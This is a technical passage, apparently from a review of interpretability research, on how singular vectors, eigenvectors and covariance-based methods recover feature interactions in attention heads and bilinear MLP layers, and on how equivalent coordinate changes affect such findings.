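That description overstates the alignment. A cosine of 0.75 is an angle of 41 degrees, and because the measure takes the best match among ten perpendicular directions in a ten-dimensional space, even a random direction would score about 0.61 on average. The singular vectors carry information about the uneven features but don't locate them precisely. Multiplying by Σ_X brought the vectors considerably closer to the features, as the first theorem predicts.

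### Equal strengths and overlapping features

In all the experiments with several pairs, the target strengths fell in equal steps. This matters because of what the steps do to Ω. If the features are perpendicular unit vectors, the ideal matrix is

Ω = t₁f₁g₁ᵀ + t₂f₂g₂ᵀ + …,

which is already an SVD. The target strengths become the singular values, and the steps between them become singular gaps.

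Suppose training leaves an error of 0.1 in each of the cross terms f₁ᵀΩg₂ and f₂ᵀΩg₁. If the two interactions have strengths of 24 and 21, the singular vectors turn 1.9 degrees away from the features. If both strengths are 24, the singular vectors turn 45 degrees however small the error is, and the SVD returns sums and differences of the features.

Equal strengths are plausible. A head that matches a name with an earlier copy of that name would probably match "Alice" about as strongly as "Bob". Its Ω would then have a large group of nearly equal singular values, and only the subspace spanned by the corresponding singular vectors would be informative.

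Overlap between features causes a separate problem. Isotropy prevents it when only one pair of features interacts, but not when two pairs do. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are isotropic. If they are both the query features and the key features, and only f₁ interacts with its counterpart, the SVD returns f₁ exactly. Suppose instead that f₁ and f₂ each interact with their own counterparts, equally strongly. The proof of the first theorem does not require the target to have rank one, so the same recipe gives an Ω proportional to f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ. Its singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1, so its singular vectors are unique and stable, but one is 30 degrees from both features and the other is 60 degrees from both.

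The toy model avoids this outcome because its features can move. A third theorem covers two pairs, with Ω fixed and the first pair already aligned. Under these conditions, the second key feature becomes perpendicular to the first, provided that this doesn't make the attention worse. This result is not very surprising, because the loss in the theorem includes a penalty on the overlap between those two features. In a language model, many heads and other components read the same activations, so one head's pressure toward perpendicular features competes with pressures from all the others. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a single head.

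### More pairs than the head has dimensions

If a head has more interacting feature pairs than dimensions, the pairs can't all have their own singular vectors. Franco and colleagues tested this with a five-dimensional head and between five and ten feature pairs, again with declining strengths. Each of the strongest feature pairs had its own pair of singular vectors, while the weakest all shared the pair with the smallest singular value. A ten-dimensional head with up to 20 feature pairs showed the same pattern.

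Most singular vectors still corresponded to one feature, which is encouraging for the method. But when features share a direction, the head can't distinguish them, and it may match a query feature from one pair with a key feature from another. An analyst who labelled the shared direction after its most frequent feature would miss these errors.

The declining strengths also determined which pairs had to share. With equal strengths, even this would be undetermined. For example, a two-dimensional head might have to represent three equally strong pairs. If we measure the squared error in its table of interaction strengths, dropping any one pair gives an error of 1, and so does keeping all three, 120 degrees apart in the head's plane. When all three are kept, the singular values tie, and no two perpendicular axes can align with all three directions.

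### Indirect evidence from Pythia and GPT-2

We don't know the true feature directions in a real language model, so we can't compare them with the singular vectors. Franco and colleagues therefore test a consequence of alignment called sparse attention decomposition, which Franco and Crovella introduced in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024). If a head attends to a token because of one or two aligned pairs of features, only a few terms in the sum over k should be large. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the researchers decompose the attended token's logit minus the average logit of the other tokens.

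They used sentences in which two people are together and one gives something to the other, such as Simon giving a basketball to Andrew, and the model must supply the recipient's name. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with public checkpoints from throughout training, they followed 12 heads that earlier research had linked to this task. The decomposition became sparser as training progressed. By the end, one to four of the 64 possible singular pairs were typically enough to reach the head's relative attention. In GPT-2, the counts were similarly small for most heads across 128 prompts.

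These counts can exaggerate the sparsity because terms may be negative. For example, the terms 5, −4 and 3 add up to 4, so the first alone exceeds the total even though the other two are comparable in magnitude. A second measure avoids this problem by using the terms' absolute values, and it also showed increasing sparsity in Pythia.

As a control, the team randomly rotated the two sets of singular vectors while leaving the singular values unchanged. The sparsity disappeared, so a few large singular values can't explain it. The largest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values, so ranking pairs by singular value would have missed them. In the overfull toy head, several features shared the singular direction that had the smallest singular value. It is unknown whether the same happens in Pythia, but the toy result is a reason not to assume that an active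 singular pair represents one pair of features.

A sparse decomposition doesn't require the singular vectors to align with the features either. Suppose a head has Ω = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ, with the two features 53 degrees apart, so that its singular vectors lie along their sum and difference. Ignoring the factor √d_head, the logit is 1.36 when both tokens contain only f₁, and the first singular pair contributes 1.28 of it, or 94 per cent. The numbers are the same when both tokens contain only f₂. The decomposition is therefore very sparse in both cases, but the same singular pair responds to both features, and its direction doesn't match either of them.

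A random rotation through all 64 dimensions would also destroy this sparsity, so the control supports the claim that a small set of singular vectors spans the relevant features much more strongly than the claim that each vector is a feature. A sharper control would rotate the vectors only within small groups. If attention remained about as sparse, the individual vectors would be no more special than other directions in their group's span.

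Tracing signals between attention heads requires a small set of singular vectors to search, but those vectors need not be the features themselves. Franco and Crovella found that the relevant vectors depend on the input, and used them to trace signals between heads in GPT-2. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines this approach to find which earlier components caused a head to attend to a particular token, and reports that the resulting signals can often be described briefly in ordinary language.

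### Position and content in vision transformers

Singular vectors come without labels, and Pan and colleagues had to infer their meaning from example images. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) adds labels of a coarse kind by combining the weights with averages over data. It first splits each patch's activation into three parts:

- the mean over all images and positions;
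- the position effect, which is the mean over images at that position, minus the overall mean;
- the content residual, which is everything else.

It then takes the SVD of Ω and measures how much of each singular pair's contribution comes from each combination of parts, such as content in the query with position in the key.

The work applies this to two models, each with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 5,000 images. One model was trained to classify labelled images, and the other, DINOv2, was trained without labels. In both, content-content interactions accounted for the most energy (the squared size of the contributions), followed by content-position interactions. Most singular pairs specialised in one kind of interaction. DINOv2 gave more weight to content-position interactions and spread its interactions over more singular pairs. In its deeper layers, even pairs with small singular values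 carried content.

The averages determine the split between position and content without using the SVD. As a check, the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict a patch's position from its content residual, and the classifiers did no better than chance. This result was almost certain in advance, because subtracting the mean at each position makes all the position means equal and leaves a linear classifier of this type no difference in means to use. Position could still affect the spread of the residual, which such a classifier wouldn't detect.

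The second step requires the singular vectors to be perpendicular, which selects one set of singular pairs from all the factorisations of Ω. The work describes these pairs as independent channels that don't interfere with one another. The channels are separate in the weights, since Ω pairs each uₖ only with vₖ, but a single feature in the data can have components along several u's and so activate several channels at once. DINOv2's singular values are also closer together than the other model's, so a little further training could rotate its singular vectors substantially. This makes claims about single channels less secure for DINOv2. Totals over a whole head or layer are a safer basis for comparing the two models.

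### Eigenvectors of bilinear MLP layers

Features also interact outside attention, in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers that process each token separately. An ordinary MLP applies a curved function to each of its neurons, so no single matrix describes how its inputs interact. A bilinear MLP leaves that function out. It multiplies the input x by two weight matrices and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. If lₐ and rₐ are the a-th rows of these matrices, neuron a computes

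(lₐᵀx)(rₐᵀx) = xᵀ(lₐrₐᵀ)x.

Any output of the layer is a weighted sum of neurons, so it equals xᵀMx for some matrix M. Both sides of M receive the same x, so only its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors p₁, p₂, …, and with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … the output becomes

xᵀMx = λ₁(p₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(p₂ᵀx)² + …

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) introduced this method, and *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed it. In models that recognise handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors for each digit looked like its characteristic strokes. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained models of the same size had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved nearly all the accuracy.

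They also tried a task with a known answer, in which a network had to classify whether an image resembled a hidden target or its negative. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target. This is strong evidence that the method can recover a computation from weights alone. But the answer was a single direction, so the task couldn't show what happens when perpendicular eigenvectors have to represent overlapping features.

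With two interacting features, the eigenvectors are mixtures even if the features are perpendicular. Suppose that an output should be large only when features with strengths a and b are both present, so that it equals ab. The decomposition rewrites this as

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²,

with one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. One output feature flips the sentiment of the predicted word after a negation such as "not". Its two outlying eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activated both eigenvectors about equally, and the contributions cancelled. With a negation present as well, the positive eigenvector dominated.

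In this case it is possible to undo the mixing. A difference of two squares factors into two linear terms in only one way, apart from scale and order:

λ₁A² − |λ₂|B² = (√λ₁A + √|λ₂|B)(√λ₁A − √|λ₂|B).

Here A and B are the projections of x onto the two eigenvectors. The two factors on the right detect the interacting features and need not be perpendicular. In the negation example, they are about 92 degrees apart. The two eigenvectors capture only part of the computation. Their combined output had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

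The decomposition is no longer unique when one output depends on two interactions. The expression ab + cd also equals (a + c)b + c(d − b), which pairs different features and gives the same output for every input. The eigendecomposition writes the output as a weighted sum of squares along perpendicular directions. If the eigenvalues differ, this answer is unique, but it may match neither pairing. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warned that requiring perpendicular directions could split a feature among several eigenvectors, and the later work predicts that this problem will be worst when many eigenvalues are large. It suggests learning a sparse dictionary from the weights instead. Decomposing many outputs jointly, as a third-order tensor, can also give a unique answer without requiring perpendicularity.

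Most language models don't have bilinear layers, which limits where the method applies. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg showed that further training can convert an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model to use them. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) approximates ordinary MLPs with polynomials. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a replacement activation function meant to keep the interpretable structure without losing performance.

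Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, used the same algebra to decompose a language model's activations instead of its weights. They trained autoencoders whose dictionary entries are quadratic forms like xᵀMx, varying only how strongly the training favoured sparsity. Individual entries agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent across autoencoders, but the subspaces they spanned agreed by more than 90 per cent when the sparsity settings were similar. Dooms and colleagues conclude that which decomposition is true matters less than which is interpretable. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but a claim that the model uses one particular feature depends on an individual entry, and the individual entries changed with the sparsity settings.

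## Which findings survive a change to equivalent coordinates

An invertible change to a head's queries doesn't change its attention scores if the keys undergo the matching inverse change. A finding about what the head computes should therefore hold after every such change, but several findings based on the SVD of ΔC do not, even with unlimited data.

### The freedom in queries and keys

Take any invertible d_head × d_head matrix A, and replace q by Aq and k by A⁻ᵀk. (A stands here for a change of coordinates, not for the query features as in earlier formulas.) Every score stays the same:

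(Aq)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = qᵀk.

The change can be built into a model by multiplying W_Q and any constants added to the queries by A, and W_K and any constants added to the keys by A⁻ᵀ. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list this among the standard symmetries of transformers. Since A has d_head² entries, Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts d_head² unidentified degrees of freedom in each head. For a head with 128 dimensions, that is 16,384.

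Compression software often rescales or rotates a model's weights without changing its outputs, and may then measure something that depends on the new coordinates (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*). Kim tested one such measurement, which ranks attention heads by the size of their weight gradients to decide which to remove. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c changes both gradients but not the head's behaviour. In one sentiment classifier, two equivalent sets of weights made identical predictions, but the rankings differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one model was 95 per cent accurate and the other 51 per cent.

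### What happens to ΔC

The results below for ΔC and its projections are original calculations from the definition, not results from a published paper. In the new coordinates, the average of qkᵀ becomes

E[(Aq)(A⁻ᵀk)ᵀ] = A E[qkᵀ] A⁻¹.

The same change of coordinates applies to matched and mismatched keys, so ΔC becomes AΔCA⁻¹. The ordinary cross-covariance C transforms in the same way. This is a similarity transformation, which preserves the rank, trace and eigenvalues. The trace equals the average difference between matched and mismatched dot products, which are unchanged by the new coordinates. The singular values are also preserved if A is a rotation, a reflection or a multiple of either, but not in general.

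For example, let ΔC have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let A have the rows (1, 4) and (0, 1).

| | Original coordinates | Equivalent coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of ΔC | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, −4) and (0, 1) |
| Rank | 2 | 2 |
| Trace | 3 | 3 |
| Eigenvalues | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Singular values | 2 and 1 | 4.56 and 0.44 |
| Top singular value's share of the squared norm | 80% | 99.1% |
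| Rank by the 99 per cent rule | 2 | 1 |
| Top query direction | (1, 0) | (0.98, −0.20) |
| Top key direction | (1, 0) | (0.43, −0.90) |

Lee and colleagues' rule for counting dimensions therefore gives two different answers for heads that compute the same function. The analyst with the second set of weights would also keep a different key direction. In the original coordinates, that direction is (0.43, 0.82), which is 62 degrees from the first analyst's top direction and closer to that analyst's second direction.

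Unless ΔC is a multiple of the identity, some equivalent coordinates reduce its rank under the 99 per cent rule to one. Multiplying the i-th query coordinate by t and dividing the i-th key coordinate by t multiplies row i of ΔC by t and divides column i by t, leaving the diagonal entry unchanged. If row i has a non-zero entry off the diagonal, that row dominates as t grows, and the matrix becomes close to rank one. A diagonal ΔC has no such entry, so its coordinates must first be mixed, as in the example.

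Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the same distinction for representations in general. The exact rank survives any invertible change of coordinates, but a rank that depends on a relative threshold survives only rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings. The exact rank is of little use with real data, because sampling error gives ΔC full rank. Any practical count of dimensions therefore needs a threshold, which makes the count depend on the choice of coordinates.

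Eigenvectors are sometimes a way around this. Suppose that ΔC = c₁a₁b₁ᵀ + c₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …, where the a's are the query features and the b's are the key features, and that bᵢᵀaⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j. The second condition means that no query feature scores against another feature's key. Then

ΔC aⱼ = cⱼ(bⱼᵀaⱼ) aⱼ,

so each query feature is an eigenvector of ΔC. In the same way, each key feature is an eigenvector of ΔCᵀ. The features don't have to be perpendicular, and the eigenvalues split the trace into contributions that don't depend on the coordinates. Lee and colleagues' toy heads roughly met the condition when the latent vectors were continuous and the head had enough room.

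But the eigenvalues must also differ for the eigenvectors to be unique. If the head treats all the coordinates of a feature alike, their eigenvalues are equal. With noisy data, the eigenvectors can also be complex, or change greatly after a small error. A researcher would need evidence that the head doesn't score the features against one another before reading the eigenvectors as features.

### A projection that follows the coordinates

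When the rank is exact, the query and key subspaces survive the change of coordinates. If ΔC = UDVᵀ, it becomes (AU)D(A⁻ᵀV)ᵀ, and AU and A⁻ᵀV span the same two subspaces, written in the new coordinates.

However, a subspace alone doesn't define an intervention. To swap the part of a key that lies in a subspace, the researcher must first decide what counts as the rest of the key. Lee and colleagues use the orthogonal projector VVᵀ, which makes the rest perpendicular to the subspace. A change of coordinates doesn't preserve perpendicularity, so it changes the intervention.

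Suppose that ΔC has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), so the feature lies along the first coordinate. If we replace the feature part of the key (1, 0) with that of the key (0, 1), which is zero, the first key's score against the query (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0. If we first change coordinates with the matrix A from the table, the same procedure lowers the score to −0.24, so the same experiment on the same head appears to have a larger effect.

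A better definition of "the rest of the key" comes from the scores. Let it be whatever scores zero against every query in the recovered query subspace. If the feature part is Va for some vector of coefficients a, this requires Uᵀ(k − Va) = 0, so a = (UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀk. The projector is therefore

P = V(UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀ.

The projector P is called oblique because the two parts of the key need not be perpendicular. Replacing U by AU and V by A⁻ᵀV turns P into A⁻ᵀPAᵀ. Applying this to the new key A⁻ᵀk gives A⁻ᵀPk, which is the original result in the new coordinates. In the example, the score now falls to 0 in both coordinate systems. For queries, the corresponding projector is Pᵀ.

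P exists only if UᵀV is invertible, which for a single pair of directions means uᵀv ≠ 0. If uᵀv is small, P magnifies errors, by a factor of ten when uᵀv = 0.1. P also doesn't help to choose how many directions to keep, which still depends on the singular values. Repeating Lee and colleagues' swaps with P would show how much their effect sizes depend on the coordinates. Whatever the result, their finding that attention moved at all is still true of the model.

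### How much freedom real models leave

The matrix A in the example is a strong distortion, and the design or training of a model may rule out anything like it.

Many language models rotate queries and keys according to position, a method called rotary position encoding. The matrix A must commute with all of these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each two-dimensional plane. For a 128-dimensional head, this leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that these are the only equivalent changes of coordinates within a head's queries and keys.

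This rules out the example if both coordinates lie in the same plane, but the singular values can still change in other ways. Scaling the queries in plane i by αᵢ, and the keys by 1/αᵢ, multiplies the block of ΔC linking plane i to plane j by αᵢ/αⱼ. Suppose the two coordinates of the matrix with rows (2, −4) and (0, 1) belong to different planes. Dividing the first plane's queries by 10 and multiplying its keys by 10 changes the rows to (2, −0.4) and (0, 1). The top singular value's share falls from 99 to 82 per cent, and the rule gives a rank of two again.

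In many models, several query heads also share the same keys, so every head in such a group must use the same A. For a layer the size of those in Llama-2-70B, with 64 query heads and 8 sets of keys, Morrow calculates that sharing reduces the free numbers from 1,048,576 to 131,072. By the same formulas, sharing and rotary encoding together leave 1,024. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that, without rotary encoding, one invertible matrix per set of keys accounts for all the nearby equivalent queries and keys, as long as the weight matrices have full rank and the heads' query-key matrices differ. Sharing doesn't help a researcher who studies a single head, because the group's A can still be any invertible matrix. But it lets researchers compare key directions from heads in the same group, because those directions are in the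 same coordinates.

Some models normalise queries and keys to a fixed length before taking the dot product. The closest theorem is for other networks that score two inputs by the dot product of their separate encodings. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (Zhao and Li, 2026) proves that when both encodings are scaled to unit length, rotations and reflections are the only coordinate changes that preserve the scores. The same should hold for an attention head that scales its queries and keys this way, and the singular values of ΔC would then be the same in all equivalent coordinates. But implementations often multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned gain. Doubling a query gain and halving the matching key gain changes no score, so the gains allow some of the coordinate changes that normalisation had ruled out. With rotary encoding, the gains within a rotation plane must change by the same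 factor to preserve the scores.

Weight decay is a better defence of the SVD, because most language models train with it. It pulls weights towards zero, in effect penalising the sum of the squared entries of W_Q and W_K. Among all the pairs of matrices that give the same Ω, this sum is smallest when the pair is balanced, meaning that

W_QW_Qᵀ = W_KW_Kᵀ.

If the matrices have full rank, only rotations and reflections preserve this balance. For these, A⁻ᵀ = A, so the singular values of ΔC stay the same, and the singular vectors and orthogonal projections transform with the coordinates.

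| Condition | What A can still be | Free numbers in 128 dimensions | Singular values of ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | 16,384 | Can change |
| Shared keys | Any invertible matrix, the same for the whole group | 16,384 per group | Can change |
| Rotary encoding | A rotation and a scaling in each plane | 128 | Can change |
| Unit-length queries and keys, without gains | A rotation or reflection | 8,128 | Survive |
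| Balanced weights | A rotation or reflection | 8,128 | Survive |
| Rotary encoding, with query and key weights of equal size in each plane | A rotation in each plane | 64 | Survive |

Training may not reach this balance. Morrow trained small character-level models on Shakespeare's text for 5,000 steps. Plain gradient descent without weight decay kept the imbalance W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ close to its random starting value, as the theory predicts for small steps. Adding weight decay shrank it slowly. At a constant learning rate, Morrow's settings would leave about 37 per cent of the initial imbalance at the end of the run. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, changed the imbalance, making queries larger than keys in some heads and smaller in others. Rebalancing the weights every 200 steps did not affect the loss, but the imbalance returned each time.

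In Kim's measurements of eight public models, the paired weight matrices were already close in overall size, and balancing them required scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077. But overall size is the one kind of imbalance that can't affect ΔC, because a uniform scaling cancels in AΔCA⁻¹. The measurements don't rule out uneven scaling across a head's dimensions, which does affect ΔC.

When query heads share keys, Nguyen and Montúfar's result compares the key weights with the sum over all the query heads in the group, and weight decay balances the same two quantities. In a balanced model, the singular values of ΔC for one head would therefore depend partly on the weights of the other query heads in its group.

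An analyst can balance the weights directly instead of relying on training to do it. Morrow's rebalancing step computes the SVD of Ω and gives each side the square root of every singular value, which leaves all scores unchanged in a head without rotary encoding. With rotary encoding, the analyst can equalise the sizes of the query and key weights in each plane. Two people with equivalent weights would get the same singular values if they reported ΔC in these coordinates.

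Yao and colleagues consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model people actually use. They agree, but reply that this is a fact about the weights and the training procedure together, and that a researcher must show it is stable across training runs before claiming anything more general. Showing this for the ranks Lee and colleagues report (two or three for order, nine or ten for lexical identity) would mean repeating the analysis on models trained from different random seeds.

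### Ω still needs a way to measure length

The query-key matrix W_QᵀW_K doesn't depend on A, because A cancels in the product. A researcher can also map directions found from ΔC into activation space so that the result doesn't depend on A, by applying W_Qᵀ to key directions and W_Kᵀ to query directions. For a key direction v, the vector W_Qᵀv describes which activations produce queries that score against v. For a query direction u, the corresponding vector is W_Kᵀu. The more obvious choice, W_Qᵀu, does depend on A.

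The SVD of Ω depends on how we measure lengths and angles between activations, because it requires perpendicular unit vectors. Many models multiply each coordinate of an activation by a learned gain just before computing queries and keys. A researcher can count the gain as part of the activation or as part of the weights. Suppose Ω has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the first case, and the gains are 1 and 2. In the second case, its rows are (2, 0) and (0, 4). The scores are identical, but the larger singular value now belongs to the second coordinate instead of the first. If we replace every activation x by Bx for an invertible matrix B, Ω becomes B⁻ᵀΩB⁻¹, which has the same rank but generally different singular values and eigenvalues. The theorem that Ω's singular vectors align with isotropic features depends on the same choice, because isotropic features stop being isotropic when the coordinates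 are stretched by different amounts.

Researchers disagree about which inner product is right. According to Yao and colleagues, Park and others propose choosing one that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Golechha and others object that directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that whitening can produce the same pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

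The coordinates can also be chosen using the data. Zhao and Li prove that whitening makes the interacting directions of their two-encoder networks unique up to sign and order, provided that the singular values differ. For an attention head, the same approach decomposes M_x^(1/2) Ω M_y^(1/2), where M_x and M_y are the averages of xxᵀ and yyᵀ over receiving and sending tokens. The result doesn't depend on the coordinates of the head or the activations, but it does depend on the prompts, and the main reason for working with the weights was to avoid that dependence.

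### Are a model's own axes special?

Researchers would have less reason to treat the coordinate system as arbitrary if training gave individual coordinates a meaning of their own. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, using 12 language models from six families. For each unit of a target, such as another language model, they found the single coordinate of a model that correlated with it most on some sentences, and measured the correlation on other sentences. They then rotated that model's coordinates at random and repeated the test. Rotation preserves every distance between activations, so any drop in correlation must come from the change of axes.

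The average correlation between models was slightly higher with the original axes (0.27) than after a random rotation (0.25), and the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. They also better matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences (0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment, and 0.071 against 0.052 in another) and linguistic properties such as grammaticality. In every case, however, a rotation chosen to maximise the match beat the original axes, usually by a wide margin. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

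The advantage of the original axes comes mostly from training. In pairs of small models that differed only in random seed, it averaged 0.003 before training, which was not distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end of training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimiser may be one cause, because it scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

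These results support looking at individual coordinates of the activations, but they don't show which SVD of Ω to trust. The experiment compared only rotations, which leave the singular values of Ω unchanged and rotate its singular vectors along with the activations. The uncertainty about which SVD to trust comes from stretching the coordinates, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also examined the activations that pass between layers, not queries and keys, so it is unknown whether the axes inside an attention head are special.

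## Why shared variation does not show a causal interaction

An attention head's score depends on its weights as well as on the activations of the two tokens, but a covariance matrix of activations leaves out the weights. Two features can therefore covary strongly even if the head never multiplies them together, and the head can multiply features that don't covary.

### What the mean score depends on

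Write C_xy = E[xyᵀ] for the uncentred cross-covariance of the activations, so that its entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢyⱼ. Before scaling, the score is

xᵀΩy = Σᵢⱼ Ωᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ,

and averaging both sides gives

E[xᵀΩy] = Σᵢⱼ Ωᵢⱼ(C_xy)ᵢⱼ.

To get the mean score, we multiply each entry of Ω by the matching entry of C_xy and add up the products. A large entry in one matrix contributes nothing if the matching entry in the other is zero. (The centred covariance would leave out x̄ᵀΩȳ, the score between the two mean activations.)

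Suppose each token's activation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinates of the two tokens are independent, and the second coordinates always agree. Let Ω have a 3 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C_xy | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The second coordinates are perfectly correlated, and PLS, CCA and reduced-rank regression would all return them as the only pair. But the head's score is 3x₁y₁, so changing either second coordinate has no effect on it, while flipping the sign of x₁ switches it between 3 and −3. The covariance of x₁ and y₁ is zero, so a method that uses only C_xy cannot detect their interaction, however much data it has.

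Choosing other token pairs can make the interaction visible without distinguishing it from the unused feature pair. If the researcher keeps only the token pairs with a score of 3, x₁ and y₁ also always agree, so C_xy becomes the identity matrix and the used and unused feature pairs have the same covariance.

### The same sum in query and key space

Queries and keys include the weights, so E[qkᵀ] = W_Q C_xy W_Kᵀ. The trace of E[qkᵀ] therefore equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries of Ω and C_xy. For ΔC, this gives the earlier result that the mean score difference between matched and mismatched keys is Σᵢσᵢuᵢᵀvᵢ.

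For example, let a three-dimensional head have a ΔC with two components:

- σ₁ = 10, with u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₁ = (0, 1, 0);
- σ₂ = 1, with u₂ = v₂ = (0, 0, 1).

The first component adds 10 × 0 = 0 to the mean score difference, and the second adds 1. The 99 per cent rule keeps only the first component, as in the earlier case with singular values of 10 and 1, so it discards the only component that contributes to the difference.

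A component that adds nothing on average may still matter in individual prompts. For example, suppose a head attends to only two tokens, whose logits are equal without the component. If the component raises the first token's logit by 4 relative to the second in half the prompts and lowers it by 4 in the other half, its mean contribution is zero. But the first token's attention weight is 98 per cent when its logit is raised and 2 per cent when it is lowered.

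A component can also change the mean score without changing attention. If it adds 5 to the logit of every token in a prompt, the mean rises by 5 but the attention weights stay the same, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. This constant cancels in ΔC if the matched and mismatched keys come from the same prompts. The mean score also leaves out what the head copies from the tokens it attends to, so it can't show whether the attention affects the model's answer.

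### A third property that both tokens share

Suppose two tokens share a topic whose strength t has mean zero, and the topic contributes ta to the query q and tb to the key k, where a and b are fixed vectors. The cross-covariance of q and k then contains the term var(t)abᵀ, whether or not the head uses the topic. If aᵀb = 0, the topic has no direct effect on the score.

If aᵀb is not zero, the head uses the topic, but a researcher may attribute the interaction to other features. For example, "doctor" and "hospital" often occur together in medical texts. A head that matches medical words with other medical words would attend from one to the other, and an analysis of these texts might report that a "doctor" feature interacts with a "hospital" feature.

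A well-matched contrast removes the shared topic, just as it removed the second feature earlier. If each query has a matched key k₊ and a mismatched key k₋ that both contain bt, the topic drops out of

ΔC = E[q(k₊ − k₋)ᵀ].

This cancellation requires the topic and the feature to make separate, additive contributions to the key. Suppose instead that keys represent a category more strongly when the topic is strong, so that k₊ − k₋ = (1 + t)c for some fixed vector c. In a contrast for that one category, ΔC becomes (q̄ + var(t)a)cᵀ. The recovered query direction now includes the topic direction a, even though the two keys have the same topic.

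Features that respond selectively to the right property can also have little effect on the model's output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, using the task of naming the recipient of a gift. Fifteen of its features responded strongly to particular names. Removing one reduced the model's preference for the correct name by about 0.7 logits, out of an average of 3.7. Removing all fifteen left the model correct on 98 per cent of the prompts. More selective features tended to have weaker effects (r = −0.56). The fifteen features explained only 31 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the model may also have stored the names elsewhere. The study covers one small model and one task.

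### What a swap tests

Interventions can show that a score depends on a subspace. For a key subspace with orthonormal basis V, Lee and colleagues replace the part of a key k that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of another key k′:

k̃ = k + VVᵀ(k′ − k).

The dot product with the query changes by qᵀVVᵀ(k′ − k). If the head uses the subspace to choose between the two tokens, attention should move from one to the other, as it did in their experiments.

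The test can disprove the claim only on new prompts, such as those Lee and colleagues used, because the mean result on the prompts that produced ΔC follows from algebra. Replacing the subspace part of each k₋ with that of k₊ changes the mean score by the trace of ΔCVVᵀ. If V contains every key direction with a non-zero singular value, then ΔCVVᵀ = ΔC, so the swap produces the entire mean difference between matched and mismatched keys, whatever the head does.

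A successful swap can't identify directions within the subspace. Any other orthonormal basis has the form VR for a rotation or reflection R, and

(VR)(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ,

so every basis produces the same swapped keys and the same attention. Swapping along one direction at a time may not help either. For a unit vector d, the mean effect is dᵀΔCd. If ΔC acts on the subspace as a multiple of the identity, this number is the same for every d in it.

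The usual control, swapping a random subspace of the same dimension, is a weak comparison. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how weak it is for activation steering. They tested a direction meant to reduce Qwen3-14B's tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. It moved the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits. They compared it with three sets of 320 other directions, scaling all the directions to disturb the model about equally on unrelated text.

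| Comparison directions | Effect at the 95th percentile | Number above 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Rebuilt from the same example pairs, with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

The tested direction clearly did better than the random ones, but its lead over the other two sets was small, and it failed the preset 1 per cent significance test against the rebuilt directions. That comparison may be too strict, because all four directions that did better had a cosine above 0.8 with the tested one and so were largely copies of it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cosines along with the effects.

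*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) also rejects plain random directions as a baseline, and instead proposes mixtures of real activations or of random vectors with the same covariance. For ΔC, a researcher could randomly swap the matched and mismatched labels in each prompt, recompute the subspace, and report the new subspace's effect and its overlap with the original.

### Swaps that act through dormant directions

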